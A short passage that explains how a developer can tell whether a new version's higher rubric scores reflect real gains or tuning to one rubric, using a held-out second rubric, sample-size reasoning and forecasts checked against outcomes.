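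The developer can check for this by having different people write a second rubric for the same four qualities and keeping it from everyone who works on B. Other raters would then use it to score both versions on new prompts. If B leads by about two points on both rubrics, the gain probably extends beyond the first rubric's wording. If the lead disappears on the second rubric, tuning is a likely explanation. But with 40 new topics, the result could also be chance, because the new lead would also have a standard error of about 1.26 points.

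A second rubric can still miss the same problems as the first, so the developer should include some questions whose answers will become known, such as whether interest rates will rise by March, and check whether B's higher reasoning scores come with better forecasts. A few dozen questions won't be enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the tournament, but the developer can add more with each new version.
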